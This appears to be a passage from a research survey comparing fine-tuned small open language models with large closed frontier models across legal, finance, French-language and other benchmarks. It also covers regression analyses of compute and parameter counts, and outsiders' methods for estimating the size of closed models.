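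In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks in Chinese, most of the specialized legal models did worse than recent frontier models. The paper suggests this is because the legal models are older, smaller and trained with older methods. The exception was LegalOne-8B, which scored 65.1 percent and beat several general models. *LegalOne* (2026), the paper by its developers, reports that the model came close to much larger general models, although the trillion-parameter open model Kimi-K2-thinking did best.

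In the legal papers covered by *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters often match general models four to five times their size. One 7B model matched a general model with 32B. If that rough ratio holds, a tuned 8B model should match a general model of about 40B, which is far short of a trillion parameters. The survey also notes that a stronger model usually writes the training answers, which limits what the smaller one can learn.

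### Firms that tune very large open models

Some firms avoid the size problem by tuning very large open models. The hedge fund Bridgewater tuned Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, to sort financial documents the way its investors do. The six tasks include deciding whether a news article matters to an investor and whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates.

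Bridgewater's *Learning to replicate expert judgment in financial tasks* describes how the firm got good labels without having experts check every document. Non-experts labeled the documents, and the researchers trained a model on those labels, then had it label the same documents. Where the model disagreed with the original label, either the case was hard or the label was wrong, so an expert decided. The researchers tested the final model on separate documents.

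In Bridgewater's finance tests, the tuned model reached 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 78.2 percent for GPT-5.5, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as the best closed model in the test. That is about 30 percent fewer mistakes. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the tuned model also cost nearly 14 times less to run. The comparison isn't independent, because Bridgewater did the research with Thinking Machines, which sells the training service they used.

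Qwen3-235B scored 44.8 percent before tuning, and training on the expert-checked labels added about 40 points. The labels taught it how Bridgewater's own investors judge documents, which GPT-5.5 could not have learned from public text. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the same labels would show whether the task needs a large model.

In August 2026, Bridgewater (2026) reported tuning an even larger open model, Kimi-K2.6, to write database queries, a task with objectively right answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning on a popular dataset whose errors they had corrected. The tuned model scored 88.55 percent on an expert-checked test, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Claude Fable 5 and several tuned open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that errors in the usual training data had held back earlier tuned models. The smaller open models were not trained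 on the corrected data, so the result doesn't show how much the size of Kimi-K2.6 contributed.

The evidence from law firms is much thinner. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, reports that a version of Kimi 2.6 tuned for legal work matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. CMS doesn't identify the test or the frontier model. Kimi 2.6 has a trillion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about small models, but it suggests that an open model with the right tuning can catch up with a closed one.

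### What each side got before the test

The amount of practice and instruction that each side got varied widely between these studies.

| Task | Training examples for the tuned model | What the untuned large models got |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between names | up to 200,000 | list of allowed relations |
| Security documents | about 78,000 | the same instructions as in the tuned model's training |
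| FORM programs | 4,633 | 6,000 characters of a guide |
| Violent-death records | about 192,000 | definition, rules and examples from the manual |
| C programming errors | 40,000 | the prompt GPT-4.1 had used to write the training answers |

The 6,000 characters of FORM documentation are perhaps 2,000 tokens, while current models can read a whole manual. A programmer using one of these models would also let it run the program, read the error message and try again. Chargeishvili allowed only one attempt so that the results would be reproducible, but this removes an advantage that large models may have in practice.

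Better instructions can raise a model's score more than tuning does. Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested* reports that frontier models scored below 50 percent on Bridgewater's tasks when the prompt only stated the task. After Bridgewater's experts wrote careful instructions and reworded some of the questions, the best frontier model reached 78.2 percent. These changes added at least 28 points, while the tuned model's final lead was 6.5 points. If Bridgewater had compared its tuned model with GPT-5.5 using only the basic prompt, the lead would have been more than 34 points. An automated search for better prompts didn't raise scores further, so 6.5 points is probably a fair estimate of what tuning added beyond good instructions.

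However, longer instructions don't always help. In the study by Martin and colleagues, the manual raised GPT-5.2's score for substance abuse in the household from 0.31 to 0.81. That circumstance counts only if the victim is a child and someone else in the home uses the substance, which isn't clear from its name. But the manual lowered the score for other addictions from 0.78 to 0.68, possibly because the model applied its examples too literally. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of classifying sentences in American court decisions, reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently failed to help and often lowered accuracy, while fine-tuning worked best.

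Strict scoring also hurts models that weren't trained on the output format. Christou and Tsoumakas counted an answer as right only if it matched the label's wording exactly. They left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because fewer than 11 percent of its answers on the general test sets were valid labels. On literary texts, 13 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were invalid, compared with 0.1 percent for the best tuned models. A setting that restricts the output to the allowed labels would prevent invalid answers. GPT-5.4 also ran without reasoning, its default in this test. In the study of faulty citations described earlier, reasoning added 6.5 points on average.

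### Labels from closed models

Closed models produced some of the labels in these tests, which makes it harder to say what the scores measure. Christou and Tsoumakas used two literary test sets, and GPT-4o labeled the relations in one of them, a set of fiction passages. Its instructions allowed 48 relations, but it used 137. On this set, the best tuned model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On the other set, which people labeled, the best tuned model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83.

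The tuned model's lead was about 0.43 on GPT-4o's labels and 0.09 on human labels. The two leads aren't directly comparable because fiction is harder than biography, but part of the larger one probably comes from the tuned model learning GPT-4o's labeling patterns. When Christou and Tsoumakas removed the labels outside the official 48, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.44 and the tuned model's barely changed.

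GPT-4 wrote nearly 59 percent of the training samples for the security-document model. This affects both the question of size and the fairness of the test, because a small open model trained on a closed model's answers has indirectly received some of the closed developer's training. If the 8B model that scores 78 in the example had been trained this way, it would fall between the two columns of the table, and its score would no longer measure what publicly available training can do.

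The test on explanations of programming errors has the same problem in two places. GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers and was also one of three models that judged 8,000 of the test cases, so a tuned model might have scored well just by sounding like it. Lee Solano and colleagues required all three judges to agree, but the scores still looked biased, because the untuned Qwen3 32B, itself a judge, had the highest share of answers that met every criterion. The teachers' rankings don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

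### Task familiarity

A model's score depends partly on how used it is to a test's questions and answer format, apart from how capable it is. The usual way to control for this is to give every model some training on the task before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs almost no labeled data, in two steps:

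1. They train the model by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. They continue the training on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and the training rewards answers that agree with its own most common one.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned 7B versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After every model went through the two steps, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

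One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its lead after the two steps. So some training adds ability that a little practice cannot. Wang and Heckel also tested base models on diagnosing hospital patients. These models scored poorly at first but did about as well as doctors after the same two steps.

To check whether the models had simply learned the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores were almost the same on both halves. But their results could have another explanation, because the second step trains the model on hundreds of problems, at least on the largest test, and may improve its reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format. If so, the fine-tuned models' improvements were real but easy to reproduce. The experiment shows that the base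 model could catch up with little training, but it doesn't show what the model learned from that training.

Either way, an untuned closed model, like the base model in this experiment, may score well below what it would reach after a little training. Outsiders can't run the two steps on a closed model because they don't have its weights. The closest test is the release-note study by Nowak and colleagues, who tuned open and closed models on the same examples. Tuning also improved GPT-4.1, which had already beaten the tuned Ministral 8B before being tuned itself.

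The usual comparison of a tuned small model with an untuned frontier model can be fair. A hospital that can tune an open model but not a closed one can use it to find out which works better on its own documents. But the comparison is a poor guide to whether the small model's size limits its performance.

### How the results fit the theory

In theory, tuned small models should do well on fixed labels and formats and trail on tasks that need many stored facts. There is a weaker case that they should also trail on long chains of inference. The labeling results mostly fit the theory. Tuned models with half a billion parameters or fewer beat frontier models at labeling relations, and extra size hardly helped. In the violent-death records, RoBERTa matched GPT-5.2 on the circumstances that had thousands of examples.

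The rules for a label scheme may take up very little space in a model's weights, but the theoretical argument left out that the model must first learn them from its training examples, which are few for the rare circumstances. About 180 positive cases weren't enough for RoBERTa to learn the rule for abuse or neglect, on which it scored 0.13, while GPT-5.2 could use the rule as written in the manual. A tuned open model with 8 billion parameters could use the manual too. If it matched GPT-5.2 on the rare circumstances, that would mean RoBERTa did poorly on them because it can't follow instructions, a problem that a somewhat larger model would solve.

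Weak evidence suggests that, as expected, small tuned models compare less well with larger ones on tasks that need long chains of inference. The tuned FORM model had its biggest lead on fully specified calculations and none on the complex multi-step tasks, although there were only 22 of those. The ticket-machine test, where the tuned 4B model trailed both versions of GPT-5.6, also required several steps in a row. Explaining C errors requires tracing a mistake through a student's code, and the larger models did better on that task both before and after tuning.

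None of these tests directly checks the prediction about stored facts, because nearly all of them supply the document that contains the answer. Law comes closest, since a model needs to know the law to answer an open-ended legal question. Most small legal models did trail there, as predicted, but they were also older than the models that beat them. The small model's win on FORM doesn't contradict the prediction, even though FORM's syntax is a body of rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that a model reliably stores only facts that its pretraining text repeats often, and FORM code is far too scarce for that. Both sides therefore started with almost no knowledge of the language, and only the small model got examples.

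The choice of tasks may also make small models look better than they are. Researchers tune small models where they have plenty of labels, and those tend to be the tasks where, in theory, size matters least. A fairer test of the prediction about facts would follow the earlier drug example and compare a tuned 8B model with a frontier model on drugs absent from the tuning data, first without the relevant documents and then with them.

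## Patterns across many models

A direct test compares a few models that differ in nearly every respect. Another approach is to collect the scores of many released models and look for what goes with a high score, usually with a regression, which fits a formula such as

score = a + b × size + c × release date + developer adjustment + residual

A program chooses the constants that leave the smallest residuals, which are the differences between the actual scores and the formula's predictions. The number b estimates how much scores rise with size among models from the same developer and date. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula reproduces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

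Regressions can use scores from other models to estimate the missing scores in the earlier example, where a small open model scored 78 and a large closed one 88. If a developer has released both small and large models, a regression can separate the effect of its training from the effect of size. If all of the developer's models are large, separating the two requires assuming that size helps every developer equally, and more data from other companies doesn't test that assumption. Sizes and training methods also aren't assigned at random. Companies that can afford large models can often afford better data too, and a regression can adjust only for recorded differences.

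### How much training compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and left out reasoning models because they had no data on the computation those models use while answering. They measured scale by training compute, counting six operations per parameter per training token. Their regression is

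ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which accounts for scores being capped at 100 percent. There are three release periods, and each of ten major developers has its own adjustment. The residual ε is the part of a single model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

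Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation, the developer 14 percent and the release period about 7 percent. The other 47 percent came from differences between individual models. Many of the 809 are versions of the same model, since the 770 entries on the main leaderboard come from only 211 base models. Each version usually gets its base model's compute figure, so compute can't explain why one fine-tuned version beats another.

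Mertens and colleagues found that scale mattered far more at the frontier. The table breaks down the change in log-odds between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
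|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Release period | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues also express this as a share of the best model's performance, which rose from 77 to 88 percent. Below the frontier, better methods let developers reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute. About half of that improvement came from methods shared across the field and half from the developer's own. By this account, a small model's score depends heavily on who trained it and when, while the best models lead mainly because of scale.

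### Why the compute figures don't settle the question

Training compute depends on both parameter count and the amount of training data. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 70B took about 7.9 × 10²³. The regression treats them as nearly the same size, although one has almost nine times as many parameters. The two measures are also diverging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its collection *Open-weight models* that training data per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. So even a reliable finding that compute explains the frontier models' lead wouldn't show how much of that lead comes from having more parameters.

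The compute figures for closed models are also guesses. Mertens and colleagues took the figures for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe them as very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model, and Epoch AI calls its own figure speculative. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth as much compute, the contribution of compute in the table would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the individual-model effect would shrink from −1.3 to about −0.5. A negative individual-model effect can therefore reflect either inefficient use of compute or an overestimate of it, and the regression can't separate the two.

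Mertens and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis without those 16 models. The best model was then DeepSeek V3, an open-weight MoE model, and compute still contributed 1.5 of the 1.8 gain calculated from the two scores. (The paper prints 2.5, apparently carried over from the main table.) But their compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is about 15 times the one Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the same model. They seem to have multiplied by its total parameter count, 671 billion, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and everything else unchanged, compute would contribute only about 0.6 of the 1.8. Correcting every MoE model would change the other estimates too, so 0.6 is only a rough indication. Still, the check supports the conclusion about the frontier much less than it seems to.

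Compute also had a smaller effect among larger models. Among major developers' models, ten times more compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger half. If we use 0.47 for the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 difference in log-odds, which is still the largest single share but no longer all of it.

The worst problem for comparing open and closed models is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have none in the smaller half of the models. As in the earlier example, the regression therefore has no small model with a closed developer's training. This makes its estimate of OpenAI's efficiency imprecise, at about 10 times that of small developers, with a 95 percent range from about a fifth to 550 times. Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest advantages, at around 60 times, and their models on the leaderboard have open weights.

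The regression overstates the efficiency of Nvidia's methods. The compute figure for Minitron 4B implies only about 100 billion training tokens, far too few to train such a capable model from scratch. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure counts only this last stage, so it leaves out the larger model's training, which accounts for part of the apparent efficiency.

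The results for small models are more reliable than those for the frontier because most of the data come from open models whose sizes are public. Among major developers' models, after adjusting for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186 times. This is a good reason to compare several models of the same size when choosing a small one to fine-tune.

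### A regression on parameter counts

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used parameter counts directly and tested only open models, partly because developers of closed models rarely publish the properties the researchers wanted to study. They ran 41 models from five families on 192 passages. In each passage, a character puts an object in one place and somebody else moves it, sometimes while the first character is away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where the first character thinks the object is, and the model should give the higher probability to the place that matches that belief.

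Parameter count, the number of training tokens and whether the model had been tuned to follow instructions together explained 44 percent of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a statistically significant effect, with each tenfold increase adding about 8 points of accuracy. The best score, 74.5 percent, came from a 13B model, although the sample included models more than twice that size. People scored about 83 percent.

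More than half of the variation remains unexplained, even on a single task with public parameter counts. The result also doesn't show that training matters little. Models in a family typically share their pretraining methods, so five families offer only a few to compare, and token counts don't measure the quality of the text. None of the models were trained on the task.

### A finance exam that depends on knowledge

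In theory, size should matter most when a task needs many stored facts, and supplying those facts should close most of the gap. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI built its 321 questions from six Japanese finance exams held between May and August 2026. The exams took place after every reported knowledge cutoff, but none of the nine open models has a reported cutoff. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out two months after the last exam. If exam questions did leak into its training data, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

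Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 83.4 percent, both without tools and at the highest reasoning setting. The gap varied greatly between exams.

| Exam | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax accountant | 79.4 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
| Public accountant, first stage | 97.1 | 84.2 | 12.9 |
| Financial planning | 100.0 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Bank counter services | 100.0 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
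| Bookkeeping, high school association | 98.0 | 92.9 | 5.1 |
| Bookkeeping, chamber of commerce | 100.0 | 96.8 | 3.2 |

The tax exam asks for essays and long calculations under detailed statutes, while the bookkeeping exams mostly ask for computed amounts. This fits the idea that a model needs capacity more for rare facts than for widely useful procedures. The errors also fit this idea. When a language model sorted the failed answers by cause, missing knowledge was the most common and calculation errors were rare. One of the researchers labeled 30 failures by hand and agreed with the language model on 26. In a typical failure, the model taking the exam explained the purpose of a legal provision correctly but couldn't list its requirements.

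Among the nine open models, total parameter count correlated with score at r = 0.82 (R² of about 0.67). With only nine models, the 95 percent confidence interval for r is about 0.34 to 0.96, and the two highest scorers, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, both have 2.8 trillion parameters. The pattern is less consistent in the middle of the range, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1 percent and three models with about twice as many parameters scored between 58 and 62.

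Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more post-training without changing its size, and the score rose 3.5 points, from 79.9 to 83.4. The gain is probably real, though K3's score varied by a couple of points between runs. K3 gained more, 7.4 points, when Sugiura and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. Both gains are much smaller than the 21-point gap between K3 and the older Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. But K3 also had a newer generation of training, so that gap doesn't show how much size alone contributed.

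Sugiura and colleagues then let every model use a command line and the web, but not look up answer keys. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4, with GPT-6 Astra now first at 97.3 and K3.1 Pro the best open model at 92.9. The smaller open models gained the most. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, rose from 57.7 to 87.6. The models searched the web in more than half of the tasks, most often using the Japanese government's database of laws. This supports the explanation that they had lacked facts.

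The gap narrowed partly because the closed models had almost no room to improve. Without tools, K3.1 Pro lost four times as many points as the best closed model, and with tools it still lost 2.6 times as many. The remaining gap is also smaller than the 8-point range in K3.1 Pro's scores, which ran from 84.9 to 92.9 depending on the program that connected it to its tools. The published comparison uses each model's best result.

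These results are consistent with the prediction but don't isolate the effect of size. The closed models' parameter counts are secret, and their developers may have trained on more Japanese legal text. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 350 times the size of an 8B model, so the open model that trails here isn't small. Nobody fine-tuned any of the models on past exams, so the benchmark can't show whether that would have helped as much as web access did.

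### A French benchmark that mislabeled its models

Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *COLE*, argue instead that data and post-training matter more than parameter count, citing how well small closed models did against larger open ones. They tested 95 systems, including a random baseline, on 23 French-language tasks such as judging grammar, spotting contradictions and explaining Quebec expressions. They report that closed models took the first 23 places and that the best open model, Qwen3-max, scored 49.1, 21 points behind GPT-5 mini at 70.1.

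Qwen3-max wasn't open. Epoch AI lists it as available only through Alibaba's API, and the benchmark's appendix lists "Qwen-max" as private. The appendix also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's models as private, though anyone can download their weights. In practice, the researchers called a model "private" if they used it through an API and "open" if it fit on their own graphics cards, which limited open models to about 32 billion parameters.

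| Model | Weights | Overall score | Quebec expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-chat | open | 65.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 64.4 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 63.6 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | open | 44.9 | 31.0 |

With the labels corrected, the best open model, DeepSeek-chat, is about 5 points behind the leader and ahead of GPT-5. The large gap is between the models the researchers ran themselves and the ones they reached through an API, and some of it probably comes from the test setup. On the researchers' own machines, gpt-oss-20b scored 29.7, below the 31.2 of random guessing, and did no better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 62.0 through an API, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain why the 20B model failed on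 film reviews.

The wins of small closed models over their larger counterparts are also weak evidence. GPT-4.1 mini led GPT-4.1 by 3.3 points overall. But on two tasks that ask the model to copy an answer out of a passage, GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on every measure, which looks like a formatting failure. Those tasks add 4.7 points to the mini model's overall average. Without them, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 1.7 points. The same two tasks account for roughly half of GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5.

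On the Quebec expressions, where the model has to know what a phrase means, the larger sibling scored higher in both pairs. Beauchemin and colleagues found that most open models scored near chance on this task and suggested that closed developers have more text from Quebec. But DeepSeek-chat, which has open weights, chose the right definition 84 percent of the time, so closed developers' private data can't be necessary to do well. The open models that did poorly were the small ones, as the storage experiments would lead us to expect, although the DeepSeek model's training text may also have been better.

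### How far open models lag in general

Epoch AI measures the overall gap between open and closed models in months. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the lag is how long ago the best closed models scored what the best open models score now.

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general capability | about 3 months |
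| May 2026 | general capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month lag is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An analysis on the forum LessWrong found a longer lag on private tests than on public ones, possibly because public questions leak into training data. A public index may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on new material.

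These figures don't predict how far a small tuned model will trail on a narrow task, because an average over many benchmarks hides large differences between them. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. On the Japanese finance exams, GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 10 points. The gap to Claude Fable 5 ranged from 3 to 31 points across the exams, each of which is closer to a narrow task than the index is.

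The same lag in months also doesn't always produce the same gap in points. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, or about 5 points a month, so a seven-month lag would mean a gap of roughly 36 points. Where both sides score close to 100 percent, as on the bookkeeping exams, the same lag could mean almost no gap.

The lag also describes the best open model at each date, which is usually very large, and small models follow later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. Size is a poor guide to where a given model stands on the index, though. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 144.9 in February 2026, the same as the company's Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters and came out five months earlier. Both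 estimates are uncertain by at least 4 points either way.

Epoch AI's index also doesn't measure the effect of task training, which can reverse the ranking of models. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, during the period in which Epoch AI measured the four-month lag, but it scored lower than the tuned half-billion-parameter model in the relation-labeling test.

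## How closely outsiders can estimate a closed model's size

OpenAI has not published GPT-5.4's parameter count, so nobody outside the company knows how much larger it is than the half-billion-parameter model that beat it. Nearly every comparison with a closed model has this problem. Outsiders have estimated closed models' sizes from API price and speed, from how many obscure facts a model gets right, and from how well it continues famous texts. These estimates are rough, and for some models they differ by a factor of ten or more.

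### What developers disclose

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters when it introduced the model in 2020. It did not disclose GPT-4's size in its 2023 report, and most closed developers have since withheld the sizes of their models too. The system cards they publish with new models mainly cover abilities and risks, and usually describe the training data in a few general sentences.

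Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 41, although they had also made several criteria stricter. The 13 companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much the overlap raised those scores. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two other companies scored zero on basic facts about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

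Releasing a model's weights lets anyone count its parameters and see its architecture, but this solves only part of the problem. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights and still scored only 32 and 26.

Developers have stated the sizes of a few closed models. Alibaba has said that Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and that Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. These figures are useful for checking methods for estimating size.

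The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, number of parameters, training data and computation used, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training data. A California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to post a summary of their datasets. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can hardly check such summaries. A model may have learned from a document without ever reproducing it. Even if a test can detect a suspected document, it can't show that the developer's list of sources is complete.

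### Price and speed

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so an API's speed limits how many active parameters the model can have. For example, suppose the provider's hardware reads 20 trillion bytes per second and the API delivers 100 tokens per second. The hardware can read at most 200 billion bytes per token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters.

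The limit depends on the hardware and the storage format, which outsiders have to guess. If the provider compresses each weight to half a byte, the limit in the example rises to 400 billion, and if it also uses twice as many chips, the limit rises to 800 billion. Prices give a similar limit, because a provider that doesn't sell at a loss can't spend more on chips per token than it charges. But outsiders don't know its profit margin or how many users' requests it processes together.

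Epoch AI has published estimates of closed models' sizes, with an acknowledged uncertainty that Li puts at a factor of two or more. These estimates are mostly of active parameters, so estimating a closed model's total also requires guessing the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 33 for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model and 22 for the smaller one.

### Counting obscure facts

Li's method starts from the argument that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. If so, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its size, whatever hardware it runs on. The method has four steps:

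1. Li collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House. The hardest came from databases and ask, for example, when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Six models of increasing size set the levels. A question belongs to the level of the first model in the series that answers it, and the seventh level holds questions that none of them could answer. Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions.
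2. Another language model graded the answers. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. A model's accuracy is the average of its scores on the seven levels.
3. Li fitted a line to the accuracy of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.
4. For a closed model, Li put its accuracy into the equation of the line and solved for the size.

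The line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀(N)

where N is the total parameter count in billions. Its R² is 0.910. GPT-5.5 answered with an accuracy of 0.826, so log₁₀(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot here. One extra percentage point makes the estimate 16 percent larger, and ten extra points make it about four times as large.

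To measure the error, Li left out one open model at a time, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 86 percent were within a factor of three. The 90 percent band runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with a band of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The two bands overlap so much that the method can't show which model is larger.

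The uncertainty is greater for the largest models, because the two largest open models on the line have only 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the larger of these, so it depends on the line staying straight well beyond the data. Kimi K3, which has since come out with open weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so testing it would show whether the line holds that far.

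### What factual recall depends on

The method would overestimate the size of new models if they knew more facts than older models of the same size. Li checked this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy would have risen by about 1.29 points a month if recall had improved at the rate of the Densing Law.

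Scores on ordinary benchmarks can rise without an increase in model size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, scores rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. Across 30 open models, size alone explained only about half of the variation in GPQA scores (R² = 0.52), compared with 90 percent of the variation in scores on Li's own test. A closed model's lead on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that it is large.

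For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted recall better than active count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 over 41 models. This fits the storage experiments described earlier, but the gap in R² is partly misleading. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two forum users who checked the first version of Li's paper in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that these models' active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion. Such a narrow range lowers R² even when the relationship is real. In their comparison, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13 percent larger with active counts than with total counts.

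### How much the scoring matters

The first version, from April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, twice the current figure. Its scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code also rounded negative scores on a level up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess wrongly on many hard questions, so the rounding raised their scores the most. This flattened the line relating accuracy to size, so the same accuracy gave a larger size estimate.

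Critics of the method removed the rounding and 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They present this figure as evidence that the method is sensitive to such choices, not as the correct size. In reply, Li listed other combinations of settings that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

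Li's revised version, from July 2026, doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the rounding no longer matters, but the estimates still depend on the choice of penalty. GPT-5.5's estimate ranges from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters across the penalty settings whose lines fit the open models well (R² of at least 0.9). Heavier penalties lower GPT-4.1's estimate from 2.2 to about 1.2 trillion because it almost always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. They raise Claude Opus 4.7's from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion because it tends to refuse instead. The 90 percent band only measures how widely the open models scatter around one line, so it leaves out the error from the choice of penalty.

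### Continuing famous texts

Nikolić's method, published in May 2026, aims for a minimum size rather than a best guess. It uses 37 texts that almost every large training corpus contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model gets 4 to 24 consecutive words from one of them and has to predict the next word. Larger models have memorized more of these texts, so they get more words right. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts. Some come from four obscure recent works, to measure how well the model predicts text it hasn't memorized.

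This produces 444 accuracy figures per model. A standard technique, principal component analysis, compresses them into the single number, z, that best separates the models from one another. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

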